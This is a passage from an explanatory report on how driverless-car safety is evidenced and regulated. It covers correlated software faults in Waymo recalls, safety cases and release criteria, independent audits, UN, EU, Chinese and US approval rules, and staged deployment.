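A 2023 crash involving Cruise, then a rival robotaxi company, also combined two events. Nusca recounts that another vehicle struck a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi then dragged the person along the road. A test for pedestrians in the road would usually involve someone walking or standing, and a test of what the car does after a collision might involve only another vehicle. Neither test would show whether the car stays still when a person is trapped against or under it. This condition arose on a city street, within the kind of domain Cruise had built the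 car for.

The first part of that sequence also occurred in the Dallas crash of August 2026, when an SUV threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car. Developers can learn from another company's incident in this way only if the published account is detailed enough for them to reconstruct it.

### One fault in every car

The cars in each Waymo recall all run the same software, so they share its defects, whereas a recall of ordinary cars may concern a part that is faulty in only some of them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles. The school-bus recall covers 3,067, the flood recall 3,791 and the June construction recall 3,871. In each case, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

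Cars that share software are likely to fail in the same situations. Suppose ten cars pass each of 100 closures, and 1% of the passes end with a car in the closed lane. If the mistakes are independent, the ten entries will be scattered among different closures. If the software always fails at one layout and handles the other 99, all ten cars will enter the same closed lane. The average rate is the same, but in the second case one road crew faces ten cars in one night. The five entries in Phoenix on 19 April and the seven in the Bay Area on 18 May look more like the second case.

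Correlation also makes a good record less informative. Survey statisticians correct for similar answers from people in the same household, and the same formula applies to cars that pass the same closure:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of passes, m is the number of cars that pass each closure, and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ten cars pass each of 100 closures and ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 passes provide as much evidence as about 182 independent tests. If ρ is 1, they provide as much as 100, one for each closure. When more cars drive the same roads, evidence therefore grows more slowly than mileage.

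A shared fault can also overwhelm remote assistants. An assistant can help one car that stops at a confusing closure, but if a storm floods roads across a city, dozens of cars may need help at once, and staffing based on the average number of calls will be too low.

When cars share software, engineers who understand a fault can correct it in every car faster than anyone could retrain thousands of human drivers. Waymo applied its flood restriction to all affected vehicles on the day of the incident and installed the school-bus correction across the fleet in 12 days.

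Updates can spread a new fault just as widely, so companies release software to part of the fleet first and watch for problems. That precaution did not stop the school-bus fault. The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, before the first incident that Waymo later linked to it, which happened on 22 September.

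## How safety cases and approval rules combine the evidence

Test miles, simulations, proofs and track tests each provide only part of the evidence needed to decide whether a vehicle may carry passengers without a driver. Developers combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument divides a top claim about the whole system into sub-claims that engineers can check, each with its own evidence. A careful developer also records the doubts about each sub-claim, known as "defeaters", such as a weakness in the simulator that produced the evidence.

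HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) lists four kinds of evidence for low-speed automated vehicles: a description of the vehicles and their operation, safety analysis, test results, and proof that the company manages safety properly. The safety case must also explain why this evidence is sufficient as a whole. Without that explanation, a reader may not notice that an important test is missing.

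### A short case for the 30 mph city ODD

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in the 30 mph ODD. The top claim in its safety case is that the ADS is acceptably safe on US city streets with speed limits of 30 mph or less, in the daytime, in sunny or cloudy weather, among pedestrians, cyclists and ordinary traffic. The company has to add the other road users because the original ODD did not mention them.

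| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS notices when it is leaving its ODD and stops safely | Track tests in artificial rain and at dusk | The software has no variable for a condition missing from the taxonomy |
| It keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead | Formal proof | A street may still be wet under a clearing sky, so the car brakes less well than the proof assumes |
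| It handles the known hazards | Scenario tests in simulation, some repeated on a track | Two hazards may occur together |
| It detects people reliably | Recordings from real streets, track tests with dummies | The recordings contain few people in unusual clothing |
| It injures people less often than human drivers do | 5 million test miles | The next software update may change its behaviour |
| It kills people less often than human drivers do | Simulation weighted to match real traffic | The simulator bypasses the cameras |

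The company drove the 5 million miles with its current software and a safety driver, and replayed every takeover in simulation. No injuries occurred on the road or in the simulations. A fleet with the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles would have a 2% chance (e⁻³·⁸⁵) of such a record, so the company can be 98% confident that its injury rate is below the human rate. The human death rate is only 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the same record gives just 5% confidence that the company's death rate is lower.

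The company therefore still lacks enough evidence for its claim about deaths. Waymo's fatal crashes have so far fallen by less than its injury crashes, which weakens the argument that deaths fall along with injuries. The company could also argue that a car travelling at 30 mph seldom kills anyone, but other drivers may be going much faster. It can collect more evidence, change the system, narrow the ODD further or openly accept the remaining risk.

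It is also hard to say how confident the company should be in the top claim, partly because most of the doubts in the table have no percentage. Even if each of the six sub-claims had only a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong could be as high as 30%.

### UL 4600 and Waymo's release decisions

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment", in the definition quoted in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023). A case for sunny streets in Phoenix therefore does not cover Boston in snow. The developer has to address a long list of topics and obtain an independent assessment, but the standard sets no test mileage or pass mark for driving. It defines "acceptable" as sufficient to achieve the overall risk determined in the safety case,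 so the developer has to justify the level of risk as well as show that the system meets it.

Favarò and colleagues at Waymo describe a safety case whose top-level claim is that the company's driverless service poses no unreasonable risk. They class hazards as architectural (such as a failed sensor), behavioural (such as a late response to a cyclist) or operational (such as poor maintenance or a mistake by remote staff). They review the case by checking whether the argument is coherent, whether the evidence is sound, and whether staff follow the processes the case describes.

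Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, explain how Waymo decides whether a particular release is ready. Reviewers use twelve criteria. Some, including cybersecurity and risk management, largely concern whether staff have found and dealt with problems. Others predict how the cars will perform:

| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | How the ADS and a benchmark driver handle the same conflicts, all caused by other road users |
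| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often cars stop improperly, get stranded or drive too slowly |
| Rules of the road | Scores in groups of scenarios and failure rates in real or simulated driving |
| High severity | Coverage of foreseeable scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |

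One benchmark Waymo uses for collision avoidance is NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger. This is a stricter comparison than the average human crash rate. The rate at which new high-severity scenarios appear provides some evidence about unknown hazards, but it could be low even when many rare hazards remain.

Waymo sets a target for each criterion before the review. The specialist responsible for each method then reports on the new release, a committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The evidence includes data from earlier releases that Waymo considers still relevant, so the decision depends partly on how much the miles driven with those releases should count.

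The reviewers do not combine the twelve results into one number, because Favarò and colleagues think risks from so many sources cannot currently be added up in a fully quantitative way. No criterion has formal priority over the others, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. This flexibility is reasonable when the evidence is so varied, but it also makes it easier to excuse a weak result if the committee wants to launch. Setting targets in advance helps, but the paper omits them, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether a release met them.

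The criteria can also conflict. A car that moves off quickly to avoid blocking traffic does better on the impeded progress criterion but may break a road rule. The software Waymo released in August 2025, three months after the company described the criteria, had this kind of conflict. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses while using it.

### Who judges the case

A developer that writes its own safety case chooses the claims and the evidence, judges whether the evidence is sufficient, and profits if it decides that it is. Favarò and colleagues cite Leveson's 2020 warning that safety cases tend towards confirmation bias, and acknowledge the suspicion that authors assemble them afterwards from favourable results.

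Waymo tries to limit this bias by separating the roles. Certified safety experts who did not design or run the evaluation methods take the lead in writing the case. The specialists responsible for the methods check the descriptions, and another reviewer looks for bias. This probably catches some mistakes, but the reviewers are internal to the company.

Waymo's stronger reply is an independent audit by TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company. Waymo (2025) reports that the auditors read its policies, interviewed staff and checked how consistently the company applied its rules. They concluded that its safety case programme followed an industry guide to assessing safety cases and the international standard ISO 15026-2. A separate audit covered remote assistance.

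TÜV SÜD, an outside auditor, examined Waymo's programme and found it in order, but the account of the audit comes from Waymo. The audit covered how the company manages its safety case and did not certify a crash rate. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for recording doubts about construction zones without testing whether its cars recognise traffic cones. Five months after Waymo announced the result, its cars began driving into closed freeway lanes. An assessor who also chose some of the tests, saw the results and could refuse approval would be a better check.

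### The United Nations method

The UN's method gives a larger role to outside assessment. It is often called "multi-pillar" because several kinds of evidence support an approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after deployment, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. UN News adds that auditors must examine the management system, which covers the ADS throughout its life.

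Each kind of evidence can expose a weakness in another. For the 30 mph system, a simulator could run all 84,672 versions of the city-street cut-in. Testers could repeat a few dozen on a track to check the simulator, then drive in traffic to look for situations missing from both. Auditors could examine what the company did about the failures. Once the taxis are in service, monitoring would show whether the predictions were right.

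The UN rules set few fixed tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told delegates in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this "safety assurance" approach with explicit performance metrics. Developers cannot just tune a car to pass a short list of tests, and assessors can adapt their questions to a motorway lorry or a city taxi. But two assessors may reach different verdicts on the same evidence, and because countries under the relevant UN agreement recognise one another's approvals, a lenient authority could affect road safety in other countries.

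The UN's vehicle regulation forum voted for two versions of the rules on 24 June 2026, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's approvals and was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

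The other version is a Global Technical Regulation for countries in a separate agreement, including the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin incorporating some or all of it into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

### What the UN rules ask for

An ADS must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This standard is stricter than beating the average driver, but harder to check from crash records. Assessors can instead compare the ADS with a model of a careful driver in the same scenarios, as Waymo does with NIEON.

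Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* describes Regulation 185 as the first to require manufacturers to prove that they have covered the ODD, using a documented method with metrics and targets. Foretellix, which sells software that measures coverage, overstates the case when it says miles driven are "not evidence", since the UN method includes road tests and monitoring in service. An assessor still has to examine the list of conditions used to calculate any coverage percentage.

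ISO 34502 gives manufacturers a recognised process for selecting test scenarios and judging the results. They can cite the standard in a safety case, but following it does not guarantee approval.

The rules also require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. If a simulated test is near or beyond the limits of the simulator's validated range, Skoglund and colleagues recommend repeating it in a more reliable setting. For example, if engineers have validated a simulator on dry streets up to 30 mph, they should also run some of the 30 mph tests on a track.

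GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a guidance document that explains the rules on simulators, safety cases and reporting without adding new obligations. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide its author compiled with help from language models, reports that seven governments, including China, the EU and the United States, proposed further work in November. They plan at least two rounds of amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029.

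### Europe, China and the United States

The European Union already had detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), published on EUR-Lex. The regulation calls for a safety management system, parameters for relevant traffic scenarios, criteria for judging simulated results, and reports from vehicles in use. Its named scenarios include following another vehicle, a cut-in, and a stationary obstacle that appears when the vehicle ahead changes lanes. It also covers the credibility of simulation tools and lists the events that manufacturers must report.

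*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that the EU takes human driving as the baseline and ties its acceptance criteria to the system's ODD. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, uses the same baseline but does not refer to the specific ODD. The difference matters for a motorway system because motorways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, so a target based on all roads would be too easy to meet.

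China's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that it requires simulation, field and road tests, as well as safety assurance throughout the product's life. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking. IGARR's *China* (2026) adds that the assessment includes a safety case and conformity tests. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that China has added standardised test scenarios to the multi-pillar approach.

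A draft Chinese traffic law would also require each automated vehicle model to pass a test of whether it follows road rules. Sifakis told 肖 that setting rules and testing compliance may slow the technology but will be an advantage in the long run. He criticised the United States for relying on figures that manufacturers publish themselves. Standardised tests let an authority compare companies on equal terms, but he leaves out the mandatory crash reports and state permits in the United States.

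In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the ODD, while the Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service. When the DMV approved an extension of Waymo's ODD to San Jose and other parts of the Bay Area Peninsula in March 2025, Waymo asked the commission in *Advice Letter 0003* to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The DMV can also withdraw part of an ODD, as it did with freeways in November 2026.

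US federal law has no equivalent approval for an ordinary car fitted with an ADS. NHTSA sets vehicle safety standards, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. A company needs an exemption if its vehicle does not meet those standards, for example because it has no steering wheel. NHTSA began work on performance requirements for ADSs in March 2026. Federal standards must use objective terms and tests, which may make it hard to adopt the UN approach in full, because judging a safety case requires a good deal of opinion.

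| Rules | Before release | ODD and scenarios | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | Safety case, audited management, several kinds of test | Evidence of ODD coverage, according to Foretellix | Monitoring and reporting |
| EU | Safety management and validation | Criteria tied to the ODD, named scenarios | Reports of listed events |
| China, from July 2027 | Safety case, conformity tests | Standardised scenarios | Safety assurance throughout the product's life |
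| California | Permits from two agencies | DMV approves the ODD and its extensions | DMV can restrict the ODD |
| US federal | Self-certification or an exemption | Exemption terms can limit operation | Crash reports, investigations, recalls |

### Releasing in stages

No approval process can remove all doubt about safety before the first driverless trip, so companies and regulators limit how much the cars drive under that uncertainty. Waymo's Safety Board can leave a condition such as denser fog out of a release, install the new software on a few cars first, cap the fleet's mileage, and divide that mileage between cities. The board can choose differently for each city, because less predictable rain may make one city riskier than another with the same ODD.

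NHTSA takes a similar approach to exemptions. It used to set one list of conditions for a vehicle's whole life. Since June 2025, it has been able to limit an exemption to a small, slow service at first and widen the terms as the technology improves. It can also change the terms when a safety problem appears.

A simple calculation shows why the first steps should be small. Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without an injury, and the assessor began by treating every injury rate as equally likely. The chance that it will drive another m miles without one is

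n / (n + m)

After a million miles without an injury, the chance of driving another 100,000 without one is 91%, but the chance of driving another million is 50%. Evidence from simulation and track tests can justify larger steps. Without it, a company that adds fog to the ODD starts again with almost no miles of evidence for fog, however many it has driven in clear weather.

Releasing software to part of a fleet first also limits the harm from a bad update. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week and have had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If an update made them ten times as dangerous, the updated cars would be expected to have about 27 injury crashes in a week if the whole fleet received it, but between one and two if only 5% did. The smaller group would still have a 26% chance of no injury crashes that week, so a first week without one would be weak evidence that the update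 was safe.

Monitoring therefore has to include events that are more common than injuries, such as hard braking, missed signs and interventions by remote staff. NHTSA's crash-reporting order produced reports of 517 alleged ADS crashes between June and December 2025. The order also covers driver assistance, and follow-up under it contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. But a crash-reporting rule misses cases where a vehicle enters a closed lane without crashing. The UN rules also require a data storage system in the vehicle, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). The stored data could help investigators reconstruct these events.

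Monitoring is useful only if someone can act quickly on the results. Waymo's field safety team can recommend action up to suspending the service. Under rules that Shanghai published in November 2026, a company must send staff to an immobilised driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes. Each remote safety officer is responsible for one vehicle by default, or up to three if the authorities allow it. This staffing costs more than sharing assistants across a large fleet but leaves more people available when one fault stops many cars at once.

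### Who carries the remaining risk

Supporters of staged release can point out that some evidence comes only from real service, and that if a driverless fleet has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, keeping it off the road means more people get hurt. A small first release lets a company find out whether the fleet is that safe while exposing relatively few people to harm if it isn't.

But pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers carry some of the risk without having agreed to take part, while the company gains the data and the revenue. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) notes growing awareness that testing on real roads is necessary even though full validation is not yet possible. It recommends involving the public in deciding what risk is acceptable, and argues that regulators need to look beyond the death rate. The international standard for functional safety gives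 this view some support because it defines unreasonable risk in terms of society's moral values. Waymo's internal board can apply such a standard, but it has no special authority to decide what society accepts.

A low average risk can also be unfairly distributed. Allowing autonomous vehicles on freeways might reduce total injuries but make work more dangerous for road crews, who would then have good reason to object. A regulator could require separate evidence about road crews before allowing freeway service, even if it expects fewer injuries overall.

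NHTSA has to invite public comments before granting a general exemption for commercial use, but it can later widen the operating terms at the manufacturer's request without inviting comments again. The exemption may at first cover only a few slow vehicles in one district, and the later changes determine how many people share the road with them.
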